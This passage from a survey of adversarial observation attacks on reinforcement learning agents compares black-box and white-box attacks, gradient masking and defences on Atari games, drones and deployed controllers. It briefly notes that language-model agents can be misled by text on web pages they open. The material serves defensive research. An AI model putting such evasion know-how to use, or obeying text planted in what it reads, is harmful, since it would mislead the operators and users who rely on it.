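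PA-AD isn't always the best baseline, though. On the Cheetah Run task, it left the victim's return at 147, while maximising the change in the action left it at 29. On the mobile robot, an attack that used the victim's own cost estimate was also a weak baseline. It reached a mean cost of only 22.5%, because the estimate was nearly flat within the budget and following it mostly made the robot slow down. Compared with that attack, Fan and colleagues' black-box attack would have a share of over 400%.

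Comparing an attack with its own white-box version shows how well it transfers, while comparing it with the strongest white-box attack shows how much protection the owner gets from keeping the weights secret. On Pong, advRL-GAN has 103% of the effect of its own white-box version and 82% of the effect of PA-AD, the strongest white-box attack.

A missing noise baseline, which Zhao and colleagues criticised in earlier studies, can also inflate the share. Counting damage from the level under uniform noise instead of the unattacked level gives these shares for Fan and colleagues' attack at ε = 0.10:

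| Task | Share, counted from no attack | Share, counted from noise |
|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 96% | 94% |
| DroneCircle | 63% | 55% |
| DroneRun | 25% | −46% |

On DroneRun, the black-box attack did less harm than noise, so its share of the white-box damage is negative when measured from the reward under noise. The 25% share measured from the reward without an attack is therefore no evidence of transfer. On the mobile robot, noise did no harm, so the two starting levels give nearly the same share.

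The Breakout shares are harder to interpret without a noise baseline. On Pong, FGSM through the substitute lowered the DQN agent's score by only 1.4 points, so noise of the same size would probably have done little harm too. On Breakout, the same attack lowered the score by 238 points, and any disturbance of that size might have caused some of that loss.

Andam and colleagues used the strictest noise baseline. They tried five kinds of noise, including one that drifts over time, and at each budget kept whichever lowered the team's return most.

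Episodes that end early distort total cost. In DroneCircle, the victim's average cost fell from 54.8 at ε = 0.05 to 43.2 at ε = 0.10, although violations per step kept rising.

Early endings can reverse the apparent order of two attacks when they are compared by total cost. Suppose a white-box attack ends an episode after 100 steps, with violations at half of them, and a black-box attack lets it run for all 300 steps, with violations at a fifth. The total costs are 50 and 60, so the black-box attack seems more harmful, even though its violation rate is less than half as high and the drone stays in the air. The DroneCircle share of 63% comes from a budget at which early endings were already reducing the total, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

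Fan and colleagues avoided this on the mobile robot by counting every step after the robot left the track as a violation. The cost then depends mostly on when the robot leaves the track, which is reasonable if leaving it is the main danger. For other tasks, separately reporting the violation rate and the share of episodes that end early would be more informative.

Some attacks do harm by making episodes longer. In Andam and colleagues' foraging tasks, agents collect food on a grid, and a team that takes longer may still collect most of it. Under the attack that reads only observations, episodes on one task lasted almost four times as long at the largest budget. Such delays can waste a robot's energy but may not show up in a comparison of returns. The study reports delays only for this black-box attack, so it is unknown how much of a white-box attack's delay it achieves.

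## Tests on agents trained to resist perturbations

Most of the victims discussed so far were not trained to resist attacks, but researchers do train some agents to keep playing well on perturbed observations. Black-box attacks are useful for testing these agents even when the tester has the weights, because a white-box attack follows the victim's gradient, and a defence can make that gradient less useful to the attacker without making the agent any harder to mislead.

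### How a defence can hide the gradient

A DQN agent can be made to appear immune to FGSM without becoming more robust, just by multiplying all its Q-values by 1,000. This doesn't change any of its moves, because the largest Q-value stays the largest. Suppose the Q-values are 0.5 for moving up and 0 for moving down. The gradient that FGSM uses is proportional to the softmax probability of the rejected action, which is 0.38 here. After the multiplication, the gap between the Q-values is 500 and the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero at every pixel, so FGSM leaves the frame unchanged. But any perturbation that changed the original agent's move also changes the scaled agent's move.

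An attacker without the weights would train a surrogate whose Q-values have an ordinary scale, which would give a usable gradient. If the perturbation transfers, the black-box attack does more harm than the white-box one. This means the white-box attack was too weak and the test overestimated the agent's robustness, because an attacker with the weights could have run the black-box attack instead. Researchers call this problem gradient masking when hidden or useless gradients cause it.

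A white-box attack can also be weak for reasons other than masking. The query-based SimBA attack, for example, beat white-box PGD on most of the camera-controlled robots, which had no defence, probably because PGD used a poorer objective. A test for masking should therefore use the same objective and budget with and without access to the weights, and enough episodes to rule out chance.

Surviving a transferred perturbation is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the surrogate's gradient may be a poor match for the victim's. In the 2026 Atari experiments, FGSM perturbations computed on a surrogate barely affected an undefended DQN agent on Pong, but the same attack using the agent's own weights drove its score almost to the minimum. The transfer test alone would have made this agent look robust. The problem may be worse for defended agents, since training against perturbations can change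 which pixels an agent relies on and so make an ordinary surrogate a poorer match. An attacker who knows the defence could train the surrogate in the same way.

### How the defences work

In adversarial training, the agent learns from perturbed observations as well as unperturbed ones. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early version that periodically added perturbed states to a DQN agent's store of experience, choosing perturbations that maximised the error in the agent's value predictions. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarial training had raised a Pong agent's score under attack from −21 to only −5, and that simple versions often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks.

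Adversarial training can also cause masking. If the attack used in training is weak, such as a single FGSM step, the agent can lower its training loss by making that attack fail, without becoming robust to stronger attacks.

State-adversarial regularization is the alternative that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It adds a penalty to the training loss when a perturbation within the budget could change the agent's behaviour. The idea comes from their bound, set out earlier, which limits the loss in value by how far the action probabilities can move. For a PPO controller with normally distributed actions, the penalty is based on the KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions:

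D_KL = ½ Σᵢ (Δμᵢ / σᵢ)²,

where Δμᵢ is the change in the average of action i and σᵢ is its standard deviation. If a perturbation shifts one motor command by 0.1 and σ is 0.2, the divergence is 0.125. The total variation distance in the bound is then at most √(0.125/2) = 0.25.

For a DQN agent, the penalty in state s is

max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where a* is the action the agent prefers on the clean observation and B(s) is the set of allowed observations, as before. The penalty stops falling once a* leads every other action by at least c on all of those observations.

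RADIAL, a later method, calculates a range for each Q-value by following the smallest and largest possible inputs through the network. For example, if an output is 2x₁ − x₂ and each input can change by 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.3. If the lowest possible value for the preferred action is above the highest possible value for every other action, no perturbation within the budget can change the choice. This guarantee holds against both black-box attackers and attackers who have the weights. Masking doesn't affect it because it doesn't depend on a search for perturbations. It doesn't cover perturbations larger than the budget.

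Frame prediction defends an agent without retraining it. In Visual Foresight, a defence from 2017, a separate network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. If the defence flags the real frame as altered, based on the agent's Q-values, it plays the action that the agent would choose on the predicted frame.

### Atari agents beyond their training budget

In 2021, Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues tested state-adversarial regularization and Visual Foresight against the universal perturbations described earlier. They used the regularized DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had released, which were trained to resist perturbations with a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004. The attack budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 were about 2.5, 5 and 13 times as large. The table gives average scores on Pong over ten games. Without an attack, every version scored 21.

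| Budget (ε) | Defence | FGSM | OSFW | OSFW(U) | UAP-S | UAP-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | −21.0 | −20.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −19.8 |
| 0.01 | Frame prediction | 21.0 | −19.7 | −21.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | Regularization | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.02 | None | −19.9 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | −20.0 |
| 0.02 | Frame prediction | 21.0 | −19.7 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.02 | Regularization | −14.6 | −20.5 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 |
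| 0.05 | None | −20.5 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.0 |
| 0.05 | Frame prediction | 21.0 | −20.0 | −21.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 |
| 0.05 | Regularization | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 |

The regularized agent lost nothing at 2.5 times its training budget, but it lost almost every point at five times that budget. Tekgul and colleagues report that training for a larger budget produced agents that played poorly.

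Frame prediction shows how a weak test can make a defence look perfect. FGSM did not lower the defended agent's score at all, even at ε = 0.05, but the two attacks that average gradients over many frames (OSFW and OSFW(U)) brought it close to −21 at every budget. Tekgul and colleagues note that the defence depends on the accuracy of the frame predictor and on the threshold for detecting an attack. The defence may also have failed because a fixed pattern appears in the earlier frames too, so the predicted frame may contain it. That can't be the whole explanation, because UAP-S and UAP-O also use fixed patterns and did less harm.

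The attacker computed all these perturbations on a copy of the victim's network, so none of the results show how a black-box attacker would do. The attacker did not account for the frame predictor, and one that did could probably do more damage. An attacker without the weights might also do well against frame prediction, since Xiao and colleagues built averaged patterns from queries alone.

On Freeway, regularization lowered the agent's score without an attack from 34 to 30. The regularized agent still scored at least 29.4 at ε = 0.02 and about 21 at ε = 0.05, where undefended agents scored between 0 and 2.2. Its scores at 0.05 were nearly identical under all five attacks, from 20.9 to 21.1, so it may have been repeating one action, probably moving up, which scores points in Freeway whatever the traffic does. If so, the 21 points reflect how easy it is to score in Freeway more than how well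 the agent still played.

Tekgul and colleagues also built a detector that uses only the agent's actions. It learns how often each action follows another in normal play, then raises an alarm when the current game departs too far from that pattern. On Pong, it detected all five attacks at ε = 0.01 without false alarms. It was less reliable on Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had recorded enough actions.

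The detector never examines the perturbation, so it should work equally well whether or not the attacker had the agent's weights, if the effect on the agent's actions is the same. An attacker could try to avoid detection by perturbing fewer frames, as in the timed attacks that eavesdroppers can run.

### Safe controllers

In the most informative recent test, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied their demonstration-based attack to six hardened versions of each victim, released by Liu and colleagues. Three were adversarially trained against attacks designed to raise reward, attacks designed to raise safety cost, or uniform noise. The other three were trained with variants of state-adversarial regularization (kl, klmc and klmr). Fan and colleagues rebuilt the attacker's models for each victim. The table gives the average safety cost per episode at ε = 0.10.

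| Victim's training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, reward-seeking attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial, cost-seeking attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial, uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularized, kl | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularized, klmc | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularized, klmr | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

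Adversarial training helped much more against noise than against the attack. On CarCircle, the adversarially trained victims had costs of 0.1 to 15 under random perturbations, compared with 48 for the ordinary victim. Under the attack, the adversarially trained victims still had costs of 65 to 72. An owner who tested them only with noise would have greatly overestimated the protection.

On DroneRun, the adversarially trained victims had higher costs than the ordinary one, but this doesn't show that the training made them more vulnerable. The ordinary victim's cost was low because the attacker had a poor surrogate for it, as described earlier. The adversarially trained victims may just have been easier to match with a surrogate.

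The klmc regularizer did best on all three tasks. On CarCircle it cut the cost under the black-box attack from 96.8 to 0.8. Fan and colleagues also attacked this victim using its own gradients, which raised the cost to 7.5, compared with about 100 for the ordinary victim. The black-box attack did less harm than the white-box one, so there is no sign of gradient masking, and the protection seems real. The white-box test also gives a more realistic estimate of the remaining vulnerability, since the black-box cost was only about a ninth as high.

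This protection reduced the victims' performance. On DroneRun, the clean return was 553 after regularization, compared with 1,137 for the ordinary victim. Fan and colleagues excluded the klmr victim on that task because its clean return was close to zero. Speeding is a violation on DroneRun, so a slow drone will break fewer rules whether or not it is attacked. The klmc victim's cost of 0.0 may therefore be due as much to slow flying as to resistance.

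On DroneCircle, early episode endings again distort the total cost. A hardened drone that stays in the air longer could have a higher total cost even if it breaks the rules less often. The small difference between 43.2 for ordinary training and 46.7 for noise training therefore shows very little.

A larger safety margin can also help. CarRun victims trained with another algorithm, FOCOPS, drove more slowly and, without an attack, earned 7% to 15% less reward than the ordinary victim. At attack budgets up to 0.10, their cost was zero whether or not the attacker used their gradients. At 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary victim. The zeros are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because the attacker often fails to recover a useful constraint on CarRun, and an attack with the wrong target does little harm even with perfect gradients.

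Fan and colleagues also attacked the hardened victims using only demonstrations from undefended policies. These attacks did more harm than random noise in 40 of 54 conditions (74%). Against ordinary victims, attacks using borrowed demonstrations did so in 76% of conditions. An attacker therefore doesn't need demonstrations from a hardened policy to attack one. Hardening may still have helped, because noise does less harm to a hardened victim, which makes it easier for an attack to do more harm than noise.

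### Perturbations from ordinary agents

In 2021, Korkmaz tested whether perturbations transfer to Atari double DQN agents trained with the regularizer from Zhang and colleagues. Korkmaz computed one perturbation direction on an ordinary agent, in a single frame, and added it to every frame the regularized agent received. Impact is the share of the possible loss in score, as in the earlier experiments with fixed directions.

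| Game | Random noise | Direction from an ordinary agent, same game | Direction from an ordinary agent, another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

These are black-box results, since the attacker used neither the victim's weights nor any queries. The Pong agent lost all of its performance to a direction computed on a different network. The regularized BankHeist agent lost 0.758, about the same as the 0.764 that the ordinary agent in the earlier table lost to an elastic-net direction from its own network. The regularized RoadRunner agent lost less than the ordinary one, which had lost 0.961. In a later summary, Korkmaz concludes that agents with certified robustness are vulnerable to black-box attackers.

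Korkmaz limited the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, while this kind of regularization protects against a small change to each pixel. An ℓ2 perturbation can concentrate its length on a few pixels and change them by much more than the agent was trained to resist. The results therefore show that regularized agents share weaknesses with ordinary ones outside the training budget, but not that a certificate failed inside it. Korkmaz also doesn't compare these attacks with white-box attacks on the same regularized agents, so the experiment can't reveal masking.

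### Image changes that need no model

An attacker may not need a surrogate. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, made simple changes to every frame: changing the brightness and contrast, adding compression artefacts, blurring, rotating by a few degrees, shifting by one or two pixels, or slightly changing the perspective. An attacker can make these changes without knowing the agent's weights, querying it or even seeing the current observation, although Korkmaz chose the size of each change separately for each game.

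Korkmaz measured changes with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person by comparing an image network's responses to them. On Pong, the perspective change had a distance of 0.014 and a C&W attack had a distance of 0.613, and both made an ordinary agent lose nearly all its points. Looking similar to the original image and staying within a small ε are separate requirements. A one-pixel shift looks minor, but it can turn a black pixel white at the edge of an object, which is 255 times the change allowed by a budget of 1/255.

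Korkmaz compared ordinary agents with agents trained by RADIAL and by state-adversarial regularization on BankHeist and Pong. The ordinary agents lost at least 96% of the possible score under each of the six changes, and most of the robustly trained agents' losses were similar. The one large exception was blurring, which reduced the regularized BankHeist agent's score by only 0.3%, compared with 98% for the ordinary agent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that robust training makes agents weaker. Nearly every loss is close to the maximum, so the comparison could hide a difference in either direction.

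Korkmaz supports the stronger claim, that ordinary agents are *more* robust, by varying the size of the changes. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 units almost completely defeated the robustly trained agent but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. If pixels run from 0 to 255, as the settings suggest, the smallest shift is about 0.012 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That is about three times the training budget of 1/255 and just above the 0.01 that the regularized Pong agent withstood in Tekgul and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible if the protection disappears abruptly once the changes exceed a certain size.

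Korkmaz argues that robust training concentrates on fine-grained patterns and leaves agents exposed to smooth changes across the whole image, such as brightness. This explanation can apply only to changes larger than the training budget, because the set B(s) contains every pattern within the budget, smooth or fine.

These defences are claimed to resist perturbations only within a stated budget, and rotations and shifts lie far outside it, so failing against them doesn't show that the methods miss their own goal. The brightness result is still a concern, because it suggests that the defence may make an agent more vulnerable to a change that an ordinary agent would tolerate. Tests on more games and on agents trained for several budgets would make this result more convincing.

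### Recent practice

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested agents in ten environments, relying on strong white-box attacks, which are the right choice for estimating the worst case. Researchers have since proposed many more defences. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that CAR-DQN improves on earlier robustness but requires a lot of computation, and that other defences use the SortNet network architecture or diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It is unclear how often papers that propose such defences now also test them against black-box attacks.

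The two 2026 studies that tested defended agents, one of them by Fan and colleagues, also proposed their own attacks. The other, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, covers three defences: adversarial training, state-adversarial regularization, and training the agent as one player in a game against an attacker. FGSM and the two attacks on selected frames, Skip and S-T, barely affected adversarially trained agents. EDGE and advRL-GAN lowered these agents' returns, and the paper's own attack, AAT, lowered them further. AAT also remained effective overall against the other two defences.

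These results again show that a defence can stop FGSM and still fail against an attack that plans over a whole game. They are less useful for checking for masking, because the researchers discuss them without distinguishing attacks that use the agent's weights from attacks made through a substitute model.

A paper that already trains several agents per task could add a black-box check with little extra work, because each agent can serve as a surrogate for the others. The most useful surrogates would be agents trained with the same defence from different random seeds, since they should be most similar to the victim. Attacking the victim with perturbations computed from these surrogates and from its own weights, at budgets within and above the training budget, would expose a weak white-box test and show how abruptly the protection ends.

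## Evidence from deployed systems on what attackers can reach

In a simulator, a researcher can alter the victim's observation with a line of code, but an attacker on a deployed system has to reach the observation before the agent acts on it. The difficulty depends on which agents are deployed, where their observations come from and who else handles them.

### Learned controllers in service

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) has a chapter on field applications outside games and robotics, which it describes as rare and mostly poorly documented. The accounts it draws on date from 2018 to 2024, so they don't show which systems still run in 2026. The table lists the systems with the clearest descriptions.

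| System | What the learned part observes | What it decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | A summary of the user's watch history | Which videos to nominate, out of about a million | Each request |
| Taobao product ranking | An item's exposure, interactions and sales | A score that the ranking system mixes with its own | Daily |
| Meta advertising | The share of one campaign's budget already spent, the share of its opportunities that have gone by, and its average past bid | The campaign's bid | Every minute |
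| Alibaba search advertising | Remaining budget, the hour, and totals such as clicks and cost | One setting of the bidding model | Hourly |
| BCOOLER, cooling for two commercial buildings | About 50 plant, weather and load readings | Temperature targets and equipment switches | Every five minutes |
| YouTube video encoding | Features of the video | How strongly to compress each frame | Every frame |

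Data centres are a frequently cited application of reinforcement learning, but *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes its production use there as at an early stage. The paper cites one facility in the tropics where a learned cooling controller saved 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load. The economics survey does not count Google's data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning, because no public first-hand source establishes that a learned policy, and not just a predictive model, ran it.

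Most of these agents receive far fewer numbers than an Atari agent, so there is less reason to compute a perturbation instead of using random signs. For n inputs, an aligned perturbation has a √n advantage over random signs, which is a factor of about 7 for BCOOLER's 50 readings and 168 for the Pong stack.

The learned part also tends to control very little. Meta used neural networks to train its bidder, then discarded them and deployed a piecewise polynomial with a couple of dozen parameters. Facebook's notification agent scores two actions, sending and dropping, and turns the difference into a probability of sending. If a perturbation moves that difference from +0.1 to −0.1, the probability falls from 52.5% to 47.5%. A DQN agent that always takes the highest-scoring action would switch from sending to dropping.

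To collect training data, Meta multiplied bids by random noise with a standard deviation of 5%, which lowered online performance by about half a percent. An attacker who could push every bid in the same harmful direction would probably do more damage.

Several of these systems also keep learning, unlike the victims in the experiments above. YouTube's recommender trained continuously on data less than a day old, and BCOOLER and the notification agent retrained daily. Retraining may make a perturbation less effective, as it did for the closely fitted UAP pattern on Pong. But the next version of the agent may also learn from the falsified observations, so the attacker could do lasting harm without computing a good perturbation.

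### Who can read and change each channel

Xiao and colleagues suggested that an attacker could reach an agent's observations by putting malicious code in the software that processes camera images, interfering with a wireless link between a robot and a computer, or changing the physical scene. They judged that an attacker could not physically apply any of the ten observation attacks they studied. The only attack they marked as physically possible changed the environment's dynamics. These are judgements about access, not tests of it, but they are useful because the channels differ so much.

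Anyone near a system's camera can see roughly the same scene and put an object in it without touching the system. A faint pattern over the whole image is much harder to deliver. 8-bit storage usually erases the faintest changes, and shrinking the image removes more. If the software averages blocks of 10×10 camera pixels, a random pattern of +ε and −ε within a block shrinks to about ε/10, while an even shift of the whole block survives. Lighting and viewing angle then change whatever is left. Attacks designed for physical use against robot policies therefore rely on conspicuous patches.

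An attacker with physical access to a sensor can change its reading by warming a thermometer, for example, or may be able to do so by obstructing a flow meter. This changes only that reading and reveals nothing about the others. If all 50 of BCOOLER's readings mattered equally, controlling one sensor would give an attacker 2% of the first-order effect of controlling them all. A small shift reaches the agent if it exceeds the sensor's rounding, but an attacker can't easily hold a physical reading to a precise value.

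Changing observations sent over a network link is harder than reading them, because the receiver has to accept the altered message, and a system that authenticates its messages should reject it. A perturbation to plain numbers arrives intact apart from rounding, but an attacker who alters compressed video has to compress the images again, which may erase fine detail.

An attacker whose code runs in the perception software, between the sensor and the policy, can read every observation and write exact values. The mobile robot trial by Fan and colleagues assumed this access. Perturbations added here are degraded least before they reach the policy, but an attacker with this access can probably change the policy's actions as well.

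An attacker can change data that users supply without breaking into the system. A viewer creates their own watch history, an advertiser sets a campaign's budget, and a person who uploads a video chooses its pixels. But each controls only part of the input, often a part that mainly affects them. For example, someone who tricks YouTube's encoder into compressing their own video badly gains very little.

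Language models are a special case of this last channel. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning in their final training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Anyone with access to the trained model can then write its input and read its output, which is more than most of the black-box attackers above could do. When such a model works as a software agent and opens a web page, the page's author supplies part of what it observes. But an attacker has to replace whole words or symbols and can't make a change as small as adding 0.01 to a pixel, so the budget ε and the sign of the gradient don't carry over directly. Reports of agents misled by text are therefore evidence that attackers can reach what an agent observes, but they are little evidence of whether the perturbations measured on Atari games and robots would work.

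Small numerical perturbations survive least well in the channels that outsiders can reach most easily. They survive well in perception software, but outsiders can't easily reach it. Network links that carry numbers are the main exception to this pattern, and their exposure depends on ordinary security measures that none of these deployment accounts describes.

### Falsified data in the field

Attackers have falsified sensor data in practice. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, which recorded normal readings at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran and played them back while it interfered with the centrifuges. The attackers had enough access to the industrial control equipment to change the data the monitoring system received. The plant had no learned policy, and replaying readings does not require a model of one.

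Attackers can falsify user-supplied data without breaking into the system that uses it. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart of 99 cheap smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps marked the nearly empty streets as congested. He did not compute a perturbation against a learned policy.

These cases show that attackers can sometimes reach the inputs of important systems, but not how often. They also don't show that anyone has used a surrogate, a copy or a fixed pattern to attack a deployed reinforcement learning agent.

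### A medical questionnaire

Such attacks seem likely to matter in medicine. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked a system that chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether a person will die within four years. A DQN agent picks up to eight questions per person, 4.2 on average, and a separate network makes the prediction.

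Liu attacked a rebuilt version of a published design, trained on public data from the US National Health Interview Survey, rather than the working clinical system the title suggests. The attacks were also white-box, assuming full knowledge of the network and its gradients, which Liu acknowledged an attacker would hardly ever have in practice. One of the attacks, AutoAttack, combines several methods. Liu's main text includes the query-based Square search among them, but the appendix lists a different set without it. Liu reports no separate results for Square, so the study contains no usable black-box measurement.

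Liu scaled every answer to lie between −1 and 1, then tested attacks with seven budgets from 0.1 to 2.0 on 1,000 people whom the model had classified correctly. An attack succeeded if it changed the prediction.

| Attack | Lowest success rate | Average over all budgets | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18% | 33% | 57% |
| PGD | 23% | 45% | 72% |
| AutoAttack | 37% | 65% | 91% |

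The averages are hard to interpret because the larger budgets allow extreme changes. Answers are scaled from −1 to 1, so a budget of 2.0 can turn any answer into any other, and a budget of 0.3 can change a person's age by 10 years. Success rates rose with the budget, so the lowest rates come from the smallest budget, which allows a change of about 3.4 years in age or 1.5 in body mass index. These rates are more relevant and still substantial, but Liu reports no comparison with random changes of the same size.

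Liu also checked whether the altered answers made medical sense, using 247 rules, such as one that prevents a man from being recorded as pregnant. The abstract gives a 97.6% success rate for producing plausible samples, but in the results that figure is the share of experimental configurations (41 of 42) that passed an initial check of physical limits. Only 35 of the 42 kept the expected correlations between medical features. After automatic correction, 40 complied fully. This is weaker evidence of plausibility than a 97.6% rate for individual patients would be.

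The attacks probably caused mostly false alarms. Only 4.5% of people in the data died within four years, so at least about 94% of a random sample of correctly classified people should be in the low-risk group. A successful attack on one of them makes a healthy person look likely to die. The success rate counts changed predictions, not worse choices of question, so the study tests the prediction network much more than the reinforcement learning agent.

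A patient who wants a different result can also just lie, which is simpler. There are about four answers to give, and a patient who understands that heart disease and difficulty walking indicate poor health can choose false ones without computing a gradient.

### The objection from simpler means

The same objection applies to most observation attacks. An attacker who can rewrite what the agent receives could freeze the readings, replay old ones or replace them completely. If the attacker has reached the control system, changing the actions directly is simpler still. Xiao and colleagues mention compromised actuators and physical changes, such as altering a road surface or a robot's weight distribution. None of these attacks requires building a surrogate.

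*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), written by researchers who had evaluated deployed systems, points out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues observe in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, when in practice it is one part of a larger pipeline.

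The usual argument for small changes is that they are harder to detect. A frozen temperature reading appears as a flat line on an engineer's screen, while a reading that is wrong by 0.2 degrees looks like ordinary sensor error. This argument is strongest when the harm is also gradual. BCOOLER saved 9% and 13% of cooling energy at its two sites, but measuring those savings took live tests of about three months, with control alternating daily between the old and new systems. Without such a test, an operator might not notice an attack that wiped out the savings.

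BCOOLER also illustrates how a small falsified reading could weaken safety when a prediction is near a limit. It predicts the effect of each candidate action on the quantities it must keep within limits, adds a margin for uncertainty, and rejects any action whose total exceeds the limit. In an invented example, the limit is 7.0, the prediction is 6.8 and the margin is 0.5, so the total is 7.3 and BCOOLER rejects the action. A false reading that lowers the prediction by 0.4 brings the total to 6.9, and BCOOLER accepts it. As safeguards, BCOOLER also has fixed limits on the actions themselves, which don't depend on any reading, and it returns control to the building's old rules if no action looks safe. An attacker who makes every action look dangerous would therefore mainly deprive the owner of the savings.

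The reply justifies keeping the change small, but not computing it from a model of the victim. An attacker can also make a small change by adding 0.2 degrees to every reading, which requires no surrogate, recordings or queries. The computed perturbation is worth the effort only if it does much more harm than a simple bias of the same size. Experiments on images and on the simulated building battery described earlier suggest that it sometimes does. But if an agent has only a few inputs, an attacker who knows the task can probably guess which way to shift most of them to cause harm.

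Detection also depends on more than the size of the perturbation. A fixed pattern on every frame is faint, but an operator who averages many recorded frames and compares them with clean ones would see it clearly. In most of the strongest results above, the robot leaves the track or the Pong agent loses every point, so an operator would notice the failure even if the perturbation were too small to reveal its cause.

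### What attackers of machine learning systems do

Systems that filter spam, phishing and malware face determined attackers every day, so their records are a better place to look for computed perturbations than those of cooling plants. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined three cases:

- Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the upper ones, which don't necessarily use machine learning, can block most attacks.
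- A commercial phishing detector failed mostly because of ordinary changes in web pages that its developers had not predicted. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence of adversarial examples made with gradients. Cheap tricks that attackers have known for decades still worked.
- In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solutions.

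The contest qualifies the query counts given earlier, because an attack that needs few queries may still take a lot of a skilled person's time. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that this time matters more than the number of queries. They also quote a comment that optimising an adversarial example takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark. A universal perturbation does badly by that standard because it puts the same mark on every observation.

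*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers lack the gradients of models that detect network intrusions, that this software is designed to prevent outsiders from querying it, and that blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, are the most practical attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested transferable attacks on a detector in actual use, but acknowledges that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the best ones instead of computing gradients.

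*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as real, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of case studies. Academics had carried out some of them without malice, sometimes against production systems. In other cases, the attack would not have achieved a realistic attacker's goal, or the defender could largely have prevented it with measures outside machine learning.

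This evidence makes it less likely that attackers currently use the methods in the experiments above, but it has two weaknesses. First, successful perturbations are supposed to go unnoticed, so records of detected attacks would tend to miss them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, though nobody can yet prove it. Second, the evidence comes from classifiers, which attackers have strong financial reasons to evade. Deployed reinforcement learning agents are fewer, and most of the documented ones would offer an attacker less profit, so a lack of recorded attacks on them is even weaker evidence about whether the attacks would work.

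Apruzzese and colleagues call for research into forensic methods for adversarial examples. Many reinforcement learning deployments are well suited to this research because they already log every observation and action for training. If an operator also kept readings from an independent sensor, or a copy of the data from before it crossed the network, investigators could subtract one record from the other and test whether the difference followed a model's gradient or came from a faulty sensor.
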